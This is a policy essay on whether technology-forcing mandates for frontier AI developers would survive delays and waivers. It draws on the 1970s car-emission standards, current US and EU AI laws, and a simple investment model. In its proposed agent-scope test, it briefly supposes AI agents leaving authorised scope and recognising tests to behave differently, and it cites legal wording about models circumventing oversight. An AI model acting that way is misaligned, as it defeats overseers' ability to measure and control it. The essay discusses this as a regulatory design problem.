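# Whether technology-forcing mandates for frontier AI developers would survive deadline extensions, waivers and weak enforcement

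## What a technology-forcing mandate is, and how close AI law comes to one

A technology-forcing mandate is a legal duty to meet, by a set date, a standard that available technology cannot yet meet. Probably the most famous example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which held carmakers and power companies to emission limits that no existing device could meet. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, stresses that Congress specified the result but not how to achieve it, so a firm could invent a device or license another firm's.

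Legislatures and agencies have often softened technology-forcing mandates after adopting them. They extended deadlines, excused firms, or declined to impose penalties that had come to look ruinous, but some of the softened laws still achieved much of their aim. A mandate on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would face the same pressures. No clear mandate of this kind binds them yet, so any forecast of how one would fare has to rest on the older cases and on the record of lighter AI laws.

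### From following technology to forcing it

The usual alternative to a technology-forcing mandate is a technology-following standard, which a regulator sets only after someone has demonstrated technology that can meet it. California regulated car exhaust in roughly this way in the 1960s. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Timeline*, a course handout on air-quality policy, the major carmakers argued in March 1964 that they could not meet the state's standard until 1967. Three months later, independent manufacturers had developed exhaust devices that met it, and the state told the carmakers to comply by 1966. In August the carmakers announced engine modifications that made the add-on devices unnecessary, and the independents left the business.

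The state got its earlier date only because outsiders stood to gain by proving the industry wrong, and after August 1964 they no longer did. Any further demonstration was then most likely to come from the carmakers. Under a technology-following rule, a carmaker that demonstrates a cleaner engine becomes legally required to build it, so it has a good reason to keep the engine in the laboratory. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had colluded to keep clean technology off the market. The parties settled that year through a consent judgment, so no court ruled on the allegation. By then John Gardner, the federal health secretary, had told Congress that technology-following rules did not advance technology. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, California and the federal government both switched to technology-forcing rules in 1970.

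The economic case for forcing is that firms cannot recover the cost of some improvements from their customers. Phil Myers, a professor of mechanical engineering who led the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970, argued (in Johnson's account) that a car buyer will not pay extra for emission control even when society as a whole needs it. Much AI safety work has the same problem, but developers already have a financial reason to do some of it. A developer loses money if a rival steals its model, and businesses will pay for software agents that follow instructions. The case for forcing is strongest where the harm falls on people other than the customer and the customer does not notice it.

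The basic risk of a technology-forcing mandate is that the standard may prove unattainable. When California ordered carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, the federal General Accounting Office questioned in 1994 whether they could, citing battery capacity, factories, safety, price and lack of customer interest. If companies can't meet a standard, the government must either stop the sale of a product that people want or back down. Courts may not relieve it of that choice by striking down the standard. In *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), as Johnson reports, the Supreme Court let states set emission limits that were not feasible at the time if the states needed those limits to meet national air-quality standards.

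### The four working parts

Any such mandate needs a measurable standard, a deadline, a penalty and a provision for relief. The technology historian Lee Vinsel, whom Johnson cites, calls the car rules "performance standards" because they combined a criterion with a test protocol. Nobody can show that a firm has missed the criterion without a protocol, but a firm can then aim to pass the test instead of meeting the criterion. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that ran its diesel engines' nitrogen-oxide controls properly only under the exact conditions of the official test.

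The deadline gives firms a fixed amount of time to invent. Often an agency must first write detailed rules, and it can be late too. To guard against this, a statute can include a hammer provision, a strict rule that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its own deadline.

Sanctions range from fines to a ban on sales. A nonconformance penalty falls between the two, letting a firm sell a product that misses the standard if it pays a fee large enough to cancel its gain from missing it.

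Forms of relief from a mandate differ in whom they help and for how long. An extension moves the compliance date for everyone. A waiver lets a named firm, or all firms for a limited period, miss a standard that stays in force, while an exemption leaves a class of firms or products outside the standard. Grandfathering exempts products already on the market. Officials often tie relief to a feasibility finding, a formal judgment on whether the necessary technology exists or will exist in time, and they may impose a weaker interim standard while the full one is suspended. Lawmakers have legitimate reasons to include such clauses, since they are requiring technology that has not yet been invented, but when a mandate weakens, it is usually through these clauses.

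### What frontier developers must do

Current AI law imposes three kinds of duties on developers. Disclosure duties require them to publish or report something, procedural duties require them to follow a process, and performance duties require them to achieve a result. Only a performance duty can force a developer to create new technology, because it can meet the other two by disclosing what it already has and running the process with existing tools.

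California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the model for the other American laws. The statute, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the mitigations they apply, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

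New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of the Californian text and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write rules. But the additional requirements the bill mentions concern reporting and publication, and nothing in it plainly lets the office set a level of safety.

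Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's Illinois entries come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
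| Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Disclosure and procedure |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year | Disclosure |
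| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Procedure |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year, from January 2028 | Procedure |
| Reach a safety level that the state has set | No | No | No | Performance |

Two of these duties resemble performance duties, but a developer could satisfy both by following a weak framework. The first is the duty to follow the framework. In all three states the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the state is enforcing consistency with the developer's own rules. The second is the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance, and the engrossed text, the Illinois General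 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports this description. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section and must assess its internal controls.

Legislators have proposed stricter provisions, but most have not become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, traces what happened to them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included that requirement. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both.

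The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more risks than the American rules. Its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Like the American rules, the EU's Code of Practice calls for disclosure and procedure: a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation, publication, and protection of the model weights. Article 55 of the Act adds a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which is harder to classify.

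### Whether any law requires adequate safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier development. ARI was about to publish its own plan for filling this gap, so it had a reason to overstate it.

The texts of the three state laws support the claim. They penalize missing documents, false statements, late incident reports, violations of a developer's own framework and, in Illinois, a missing audit. A large developer that covered all ten topics with lax commitments, kept to them and was truthful about what it did would owe no penalty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* interprets SB 53 more generously, as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The words "due care" appear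 in the statute only in the legislature's opening findings, which carry no penalty. The same commentary later describes the law as governance by transparency, which fits the operative sections much better.

ARI's sentence seems too strong as a claim about all laws, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk itself. A provider with complete paperwork would still be in breach if it had mitigated nothing. It is unclear how much stronger the European duty is in practice, because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A provider can argue that applying the best available safeguards is enough, in which case the duty follows existing technology. A bolder regulator might insist on a lower level of risk than present safeguards can achieve. That would be a limited form of technology forcing, since engineers would have no number or date to work towards.

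The American federal government has shown that it can hold back a model's release without setting a standard. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect kept Anthropic from freely deploying its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. CSIS notes that the executive order of that month set up only a voluntary scheme for government access before release. A company in this position faces something like a sanction but has no published target, so it cannot tell what it would have to invent to satisfy the government.

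*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's own plan, comes closer to a mandate. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework and could never lower the margin of safety from one cycle to the next. Proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand what no developer has yet done. Under the plan, a developer that demonstrates a stronger measure should also prompt stricter requirements in the next cycle. This part is technology-following, and it gives developers the same reason the carmakers had to keep quiet about a good engine, since revealing an advance can lead to stricter rules.

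### Three mandates that would force technology

A true technology-forcing mandate would have to specify a result. The three candidate rules below show what that might involve, using illustrative numbers. Each would force technology only if its level were set above what developers can already reach.

The first is a tested limit on how often agents leave their authorised scope. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs or using accounts, and its scope is the set of systems and actions that its user has permitted. Examiners would give the agent a fixed set of tasks, some of which are easiest to finish by leaving that scope, and would measure the share of runs in which it does so. The law would cap that share. A low cap would require a large test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, examiners would need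 about 30,000 independent runs without a breach. They would also have to keep the agent from recognising the test and behaving differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Existing law barely covers this subject. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", but it sets no numerical limit.

Security against the theft of model weights by a foreign state is harder to measure, because successful thefts may go unnoticed, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence of security. The law could instead require developers to withstand a specified attack. A government team with a set budget, a set number of months and perhaps an accomplice on the staff would try to copy the weights, and the developer would pass if the team failed or if the developer caught it in time. Examiners could also measure how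 fast data can leave the building. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 116 days to extract one terabyte of weights. Current state law falls far short of this. Under the incident-reporting rules of SB 53 and of the New York and Illinois texts, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter also counts a theft that results in property damage or loss.

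A requirement to mark AI output reliably would oblige developers to build a signal into the text, images or sound their models produce, so that a detector could later recognise it. The rule would have to limit both the share of marked items the detector misses and the share of human work it wrongly flags, because a detector could avoid all misses by flagging everything. Examiners would hold the rate of wrongly flagged human work constant and measure how many marked items the detector still recognises after ordinary handling (cropping, compression, translation, paraphrase). Even a low rate of false flags matters, because a university that runs 50,000 honest essays through a detector that errs once in a thousand will accuse about 50 students who wrote their own work. The law would also have to set a minimum length, because a short sentence offers few places to hide a signal, and specify whether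 the mark must survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

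## The 1970 car emission standards: delayed, relaxed and largely met

The American car standards of the 1970s are the best-documented case of a technology-forcing mandate that was delayed and relaxed. On December 31, 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide (a poisonous gas) by at least 90 per cent from their 1970 levels by model year 1975. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. New cars became far cleaner, even though the hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit took effect six years late, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit before any carmaker had to meet it.

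### A one-year escape hatch

Congress knew that it was asking for something that might prove impossible. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the appeals court's opinion in the carmakers' challenge to the law's administration, recalls that Senator Baker wanted a "realistic escape hatch". The Act therefore let manufacturers ask the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a suspension, which amounted to a one-year extension. The head of the agency could grant it only if he found all of the following:

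- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The manufacturers had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards.
- The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
- Neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that such technology was available.

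A carmaker applying for a delay had to prove that the technology to meet the standards was not available, so doubt counted against the carmaker. If its application succeeded, it still had to meet interim standards, which the Act required EPA to set at the strictest level that available technology could achieve, allowing for cost.

Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, who headed EPA, refused all five on May 12. No car had yet stayed within the limits for the 50,000 miles the law required, but he thought the companies had time to finish the work. The National Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but that the larger manufacturers might still qualify if they could replace worn catalysts, average emissions across the cars they produced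 and count on low-lead fuel. Ruckelshaus considered the report consistent with his refusal.

The four American applicants went to court. In February 1973 the judges sent the applications back to EPA, partly because they thought wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. But they rejected the carmakers' claim that "available" technology meant technology that already existed when the companies applied. Under that reading, EPA would have had to ignore anything engineers could still develop before production began, and the mandate would have come close to a technology-following standard. Leventhal's opinion let the agency forecast progress, provided it could show that its forecast was reliable.

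### The decision of April 1973

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March and announced his decision on April 11. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces his reasons. He granted the suspension even though the technology looked much better than it had when he refused one. Three GM test cars had by then finished 50,000 miles within the limits. The catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, made this possible. The National Academy estimated that emission controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including about $57 for the catalyst.

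But the court had asked for a high degree of confidence. EPA's staff therefore calculated the share of each company's sales that would almost certainly pass certification, the test of prototypes that precedes production. GM could certify at least 93 per cent, Ford 55 per cent, American Motors and International Harvester 26 per cent each, and Chrysler none. The industry-wide figure was 66 per cent. Ruckelshaus described these figures as "confident minimums" but judged 66 per cent too low to satisfy basic demand for new cars.

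Ruckelshaus worried most about manufacturing, because the industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and nobody had mass-produced them. He wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings, since they had an obvious interest in predicting problems. He gave more weight to similar warnings from two catalyst-industry suppliers, because a delay would cost them sales.

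Ruckelshaus decided to force catalysts onto 1975 cars shipped to California, which made up about a tenth of national sales, rather than require them on every conventional car or let the industry do without them for a year. GM and Ford had proposed starting there. He also considered using a single national limit to bring in some catalysts everywhere, but thought it would distribute the work badly, because companies that lagged in emission control might need catalysts on nearly all their cars while the leaders needed hardly any. Under the California plan, every company would have to learn to build them across its range.

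Federal law normally pre-empts state emission limits on new cars, but EPA could let California enforce stricter ones. California had asked for a 1975 carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams per mile. Ruckelshaus refused and imposed a federal limit of 9 grams on cars shipped to the state, to make sure that carmakers used catalysts. The table shows the resulting limits for passenger cars. Most multipurpose vehicles fell under the rules for light trucks.

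| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal standard, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Federal interim standard, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Statutory standard | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 in 1975, 0.4 from 1976 |

The national interim standard was itself a substantial requirement. It halved the previous year's hydrocarbon limit and nearly halved the carbon monoxide limit. A car that met it emitted about 83 per cent less of both pollutants than an uncontrolled car, compared with about 95 per cent less under the full standard.

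Both sides attacked the decision. According to Time magazine, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation", GM's chairman was "dismayed", and Henry Ford II doubted that his company could meet even the interim limits without putting "expensive, untried catalysts" on most of its cars. Ruckelshaus expected carmakers to need catalysts on only about 10 per cent of the 1975 cars they sold outside California.

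Henry Ford was closer on the number of catalysts, but he was wrong to expect them to be a burden. In March 1975 Constance Holden reported in *Science*, in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), that GM was fitting catalysts to 85 per cent of its cars. The company had called this out of the question two years earlier. Carmakers had previously reduced emissions by detuning their engines, which wasted fuel. Catalysts let them tune engines for efficiency again, and according to Holden the fuel savings more than covered the extra cost. An interim standard had helped to spread catalysts across the country, even though Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet it without them.

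This kind of relief depends on a standard that comes in degrees. EPA could enforce 1.5 grams while carmakers worked towards 0.41. A regulator could similarly relax a cap on how often AI agents leave their authorised scope, temporarily holding developers to 1 breach in 1,000 runs if they could not reach 1 in 10,000 by the deadline. A test of how well developers protect model weights from theft could also start by giving the attackers a smaller budget. But if a law simply required a model to be safe, the regulator would have no obvious weaker level to enforce during a suspension.

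### Fuel shortages, sulphuric acid and further delay

The 1973 suspension delayed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to model year 1976, and Congress delayed them again after the fuel shortages of the following winter. The Senate's text of the new law, in the Congressional Record's *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974* (1974), changed the date to 1977 and kept the interim standards for 1976. It also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams from 1976 to 1978, with a limit of 2.0 grams for 1977. Holden gives the same final dates for the law as it stood in 1975. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, presented the car provisions as a way to give manufacturers certainty about the 1976 model year.

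The bill also allowed manufacturers to apply for another one-year suspension, this time for 1977. The original Act had offered one year of relief from the 1975 limits, which EPA had already granted. By renewing the offer, Congress gave the companies reason to expect that limits on relief would be negotiable.

The carmakers applied for the new suspension, but according to Holden they really wanted a five-year freeze of the existing limits from 1977. She counted this as a seven-year retreat from the original deadlines. In January 1975 President Gerald Ford proposed a compromise. For five years, the whole country would adopt California's limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and keep the existing national limit on nitrogen oxides, and the carmakers would promise to improve fuel economy by 40 per cent between 1974 and 1980. A member of Muskie's subcommittee staff told Holden that this was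 a bad bargain, because the carmakers had already made most of the fuel economy improvement in their 1975 models.

The catalytic converters that carmakers had adopted to meet the standards then became a reason for further delay. Petrol contains sulphur, which leaves the engine as sulphur dioxide, and a catalytic converter turns some of this into sulphuric acid mist. Holden reported that cars with catalysts could emit up to ten times as much of the acid as cars without them, and at street level, where people breathe it. Russell Train, who now headed EPA, concluded after hearings that the mist was a potentially serious health hazard. He granted the second suspension, which moved the full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978, and recommended that Congress delay them further. In June 1975 President Ford went beyond Train's recommendation and asked Congress to keep the current limits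 through model year 1981 (Ford 1975, *Statement by the President*).

The evidence on sulphuric acid was thin. The president accepted that existing converters posed no immediate danger, but he worried that stricter limits would require converters with an extra air supply, which could roughly double the acid. EPA had estimated that, in average weather, the acid could become a serious health problem by 1981 under the existing interim standards, or by 1979 if California's limits applied nationwide. Yet the Energy Resources Council, whose memorandum accompanied Ford's statement, admitted that nobody could precisely measure how much acid cars emitted or how much of it reached the air people breathe. An EPA researcher told Holden that the risks were beginning to look overblown.

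Another remedy, removing the sulphur from petrol, would have left the emission limits unchanged. Refiners could have done this at a capital cost that the Council put at $2 billion to $4 billion, adding one or two cents to the price of a gallon. The Council objected that refiners were already trying to expand domestic capacity and would need more crude oil. This may have been reasonable, but it had more to do with energy policy than with what carmakers could build.

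The administration had a stronger case about the next generation of catalysts. A three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants in one unit without adding to the acid, but it works only when the air-fuel ratio stays within about half a per cent of the ideal. In normal production cars, the ratio varied by 7 to 10 per cent. Each car would therefore need an oxygen sensor and a control system to correct the mixture continuously, and most would probably need electronic fuel injection. Component makers had testified that they would need three to five years to design, manufacture and deliver the injection equipment. Counting from 1975, it would have arrived between 1978 and 1980, too late for the 1977 models.

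Congress settled the timetable in 1977. *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, an article in the policy magazine *Resources*, reports that the amendments kept the existing limits for two more years. They then set stricter limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for 1980, and on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides for 1981. They kept the 0.4-gram target for nitrogen oxides only as a research objective. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the new binding limit as 1.0 gram, two and a half times the original. The amendments also let EPA waive the stricter carbon monoxide limit for 1981 if it found that a waiver served the national interest and would not endanger public health. Small manufacturers could get more time to meet the nitrogen oxide limit.

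Some of the reasons for relaxing the nitrogen oxide limit were respectable. Ruckelshaus said in 1973 that new medical evidence showed the limit was unreasonably strict. The Energy Resources Council noted that power plants and other stationary sources emitted most of the pollutant, so even the full standard for cars would bring only two more of the ten problem regions within the air-quality limit by 1985. But by the time Holden wrote, newer research was suggesting that nitrogen oxides were more dangerous than scientists had thought, so Congress did not have settled medical evidence on either side.

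### Which limits took effect, and when

| Pollutant | Original limit and model year | Limit that took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile, 1975 | 0.41 grams, 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile, 1975 | 3.4 grams, 1981, subject to waivers | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile, 1976 | 1.0 gram, 1981 | 5 years, for a weaker limit |

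EPA's suspensions in 1973 and 1975 accounted for two years of the delay on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Congress added the rest, three years for hydrocarbons and four for carbon monoxide.

Any new cars that received EPA waivers for carbon monoxide in the early 1980s reached 3.4 grams later than 1981. Carmakers also demonstrated compliance by certifying prototypes, and Ruckelshaus had acknowledged in 1973 that some production cars would inevitably exceed the certification limits during their useful lives.

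For nitrogen oxides, the original limit took much longer to return. Lee and colleagues report that amendments in 1990 required a 60 per cent reduction by 1994. That would cut a limit of 1.0 gram to 0.4 grams, the level Congress had first demanded for 1976. Technology does not seem to have been the obstacle for all of those 18 years. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation, written after the 1977 amendments, described the three-way converter as the only device then on production cars that could meet the original 1976 standards. This suggests that after a few years the relaxed limit required less than the best available cars could achieve, though it does not prove that every model could have met the original standards.

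To estimate the extra pollution from the delay, suppose that ten million cars, about one model year's sales, each ran 50,000 miles exactly at the federal interim limits instead of the statutory ones. They would emit about 5.8 million extra tonnes of carbon monoxide and half a million extra tonnes of hydrocarbons. But the Energy Resources Council projected that average carbon monoxide levels in the worst-affected regions would fall about 70 per cent between 1970 and 1985 under any of the limits it compared, because new cars were replacing much dirtier old ones. The Council was arguing for a freeze and had reason to play down the difference, but it was right that the interim standards had already secured most of the improvement, which came from replacing uncontrolled cars.

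According to the National Academies, conventional pollution from American cars and other light vehicles fell by 65 per cent between 1970 and 2005, while the miles they travelled rose by 160 per cent, so pollution per mile fell by about 87 per cent. The 1970 Act accounts for only part of this fall, since regulators tightened the limits again in the 1990s. The Act's larger goal of healthy air was also delayed. States were supposed to meet the national air-quality standards by 1975 or 1976, but the 1977 amendments gave them until the end of 1982, with possible waivers to 1987 for carbon monoxide and smog.

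### Did delay weaken the law or save it?

Critics at the time thought each delay made the next one easier to get. Stephen Miller, a former EPA official, told Holden that Detroit had been promising since the 1950s to produce a better engine if it had more time. Robert Low, who ran New York City's environmental agency, complained of a "double standard" under which cities had to keep to their timetables while carmakers won repeated delays. The renewed suspension clause of 1974 and the later request for a five-year freeze support the critics' view that delays made further delays easier to get.

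The history of Chrysler may support it too. According to research by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, summarised in *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008), GM and Ford invested heavily in emission control. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) suggests that Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that regulators would enforce the Act. In April 1973, EPA estimated that GM could certify almost its whole range and Chrysler none of its own. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, since Chrysler was the smallest of the three big carmakers and might have fallen behind even while trying.

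The delays can also be read more favourably. On EPA's own figures, cars making up as much as a third of the industry's sales might have failed certification for 1975, and it is hard to believe that any government would have kept them off the market. A short suspension, with demanding interim standards and catalysts in California, got the new technology into production while keeping pressure on manufacturers. The air-to-fuel problem also helps justify some of the later delay, because no penalty would have produced reliable oxygen sensors and fuel injection for a whole fleet by 1977.

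Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, make the favourable case by comparing emission controls with airbags. In 1969 the Department of Transportation set out to force carmakers to install automatic crash protection, and its 1970 rule set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats. The industry had introduced airbags by 1973 and catalytic converters by 1975, yet airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process rather than to complexity or cost. As Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the argument, the road-safety agency could postpone its own standards, whereas EPA needed an Act of Congress to grant delays. Carmakers therefore found EPA harder to resist.

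Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". They argue that a device's introduction does not show how hard it was to develop, particularly when carmakers and their suppliers had to develop it together. The three-way catalyst supports their point, since its timing depended on components that other firms had to supply. But their objection is compatible with the institutional explanation, and in earlier work on patents they found that the emission rules did increase innovation.

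A bigger problem for Gerard and Lave's argument is that Congress granted more of the delay than EPA did. Having to go to Congress did not stop the carmakers from getting extensions. It may have helped more modestly, because they had to win each long extension in public, and each one set a new date and new limits. The Act's rigidity could also work against EPA, because an agency that can offer only a single year's relief may have to choose between blocking sales and backing down. Chrysler may have expected EPA to back down.

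The favourable reading is more convincing for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, while nitrogen oxides are a better example of erosion. For the first two, Congress delayed the deadlines but kept the original limits, and carmakers were already mass-producing a device that had turned out to save fuel. For nitrogen oxides, Congress relaxed the limit itself. In 1975 the three-way catalyst was still at an early stage and the medical evidence was disputed, so the limit was hard to defend when Congress reopened the law. If a mandate on frontier developers contained several standards, the most likely to be relaxed would be one for which developers had no working safeguard and experts still disagreed about the harm.

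## How the prospect of an extension changes what firms invest

If Chrysler neglected emission control in the early 1970s because it expected the government to relent, it had a sound commercial reason. A government sets a strict deadline to make firms invest beforehand. If the firms reach the deadline unready, enforcement comes too late to produce that investment and may close factories and take products off the market, so the government prefers to relent. Firms can foresee this from the start, which gives them less reason to invest. This is called the commitment problem, because the government cannot bind itself in advance to a threat it will not want to carry out.

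EPA could in theory have shut the car industry down if its cars failed to meet emissions standards, but by one senator's estimate about one American job in seven depended on car production. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court that heard the carmakers' challenge in 1973, said this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Senator Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown were in sight.

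Suppose that complying costs a firm C, and that an unready firm loses L if the deadline holds and nothing if the government grants an extension. If p is the probability that the deadline holds when the firm is unready, the firm should invest when p × L is greater than C. For example, a firm that can spend $2 billion to avoid a $10 billion loss should invest if it thinks the deadline has more than a 20 per cent chance of holding. Doubling the loss doesn't increase the firm's incentive to invest if it also makes the government half as likely to enforce the deadline.

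A firm may hesitate even when these odds favour investing, because waiting lets it find out whether the rule will survive before it spends money it can't recover. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) found this behaviour among American coal plants during a legal challenge to pollution rules. Plants that were less likely to be regulated because of the challenge were less likely to install scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from flue gas. They tended to buy emission permits or switch to lower-sulphur coal, which let them decide on scrubbers later. The doubt in this case came from the courts, but a possible extension would give a firm the same reason to wait.

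### An invented example with three developers

A government is more likely to extend a deadline when more firms are unready, because it can do without one firm's products more easily than without most of an industry's. In an example with invented numbers, three frontier developers can each spend $2 billion to meet a mandate on time. An unready developer loses $10 billion if the deadline holds and nothing if the government extends it. The deadline holds with probability 0.8 if only one developer is unready, but with probability 0.1 if two or more are.

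A developer that expects both rivals to be ready would lose 0.8 × $10 billion, or $8 billion on average, by staying unready. That is more than the $2 billion cost of complying, so it invests, and "all invest" is stable because no developer gains by dropping out alone. A developer that expects neither rival to be ready would lose only 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion on average. That is less than the cost of complying, so it does not invest, and "none invests" is stable too. No other combination is stable. If two developers invest, the third would do better by investing too, and if only one invests, it would save money by stopping.

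The same law can therefore produce full compliance or none, depending on what the developers expect of one another. With these numbers, a developer is better off investing whenever it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that both rivals will be ready. But if all three keep saying publicly that nobody can meet the standard, they may persuade each other that an extension is coming.

Now suppose the law charges each unready developer $3 billion whenever the government grants an extension. The table compares a developer's expected loss from staying unready with and without the charge. Complying costs $2 billion in every row.

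| Rivals that are ready | Chance that the deadline holds if this developer is unready | Expected loss without the charge | Expected loss with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.8 | $8.0 billion | $8.6 billion |
| One | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| None | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | $3.7 billion |

With the charge, investing costs a developer less than staying unready, whatever its rivals do, so "all invest" is the only remaining outcome. Any charge above about $1.1 billion would have this effect at these probabilities. A charge above $2 billion would work even if the developers were certain of an extension, provided that they expected to pay it. They would still invest under the $3 billion charge as long as they put the chance of the government collecting it above 37 per cent. A charge is also more credible than a ban on sales, because it leaves the products on the market. A nonconformance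 penalty works on the same principle.

The drop from 0.8 to 0.1 is the least certain part of the example. The judges in 1973 were inclined to agree with EPA that the Act's basic requirements would be met if the industry could generally satisfy demand for new cars, even with fewer models. But they also thought the government would probably relax the limits if any one of the three big carmakers failed to meet them, so 0.8 would have been too high for that industry. That figure is more plausible for AI because customers can often switch to another developer's model, although the remaining developers would need enough computing capacity to serve them.

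### What the formal models assume and find

In *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, Karp (2008) found the same two outcomes in a model of pollution control. Many small firms each decide whether to make a single large investment. The regulator then sets one emission limit for all of them, at the level that is then best for society. When more firms invest, cutting pollution becomes cheaper, so the regulator chooses a stricter limit, which makes the investment more worthwhile. In general, either all the firms invest or none do. A single firm appears to face uncertainty about what the regulator will do, but that uncertainty really comes from not knowing what the other firms will do.

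Karp also found that if each firm has slightly different private information about conditions in the industry, only one outcome remains, and it is the best available under a uniform limit. In the standard theory of such games, an undecided firm behaves as if every possible number of investing rivals were equally likely. Each of the three developers would then expect to lose about $3.3 billion by staying unready, so they would invest without any charge. They would not invest if complying cost $4 billion. The bad outcome in the example is therefore not inevitable, but it becomes more likely as compliance gets more expensive.

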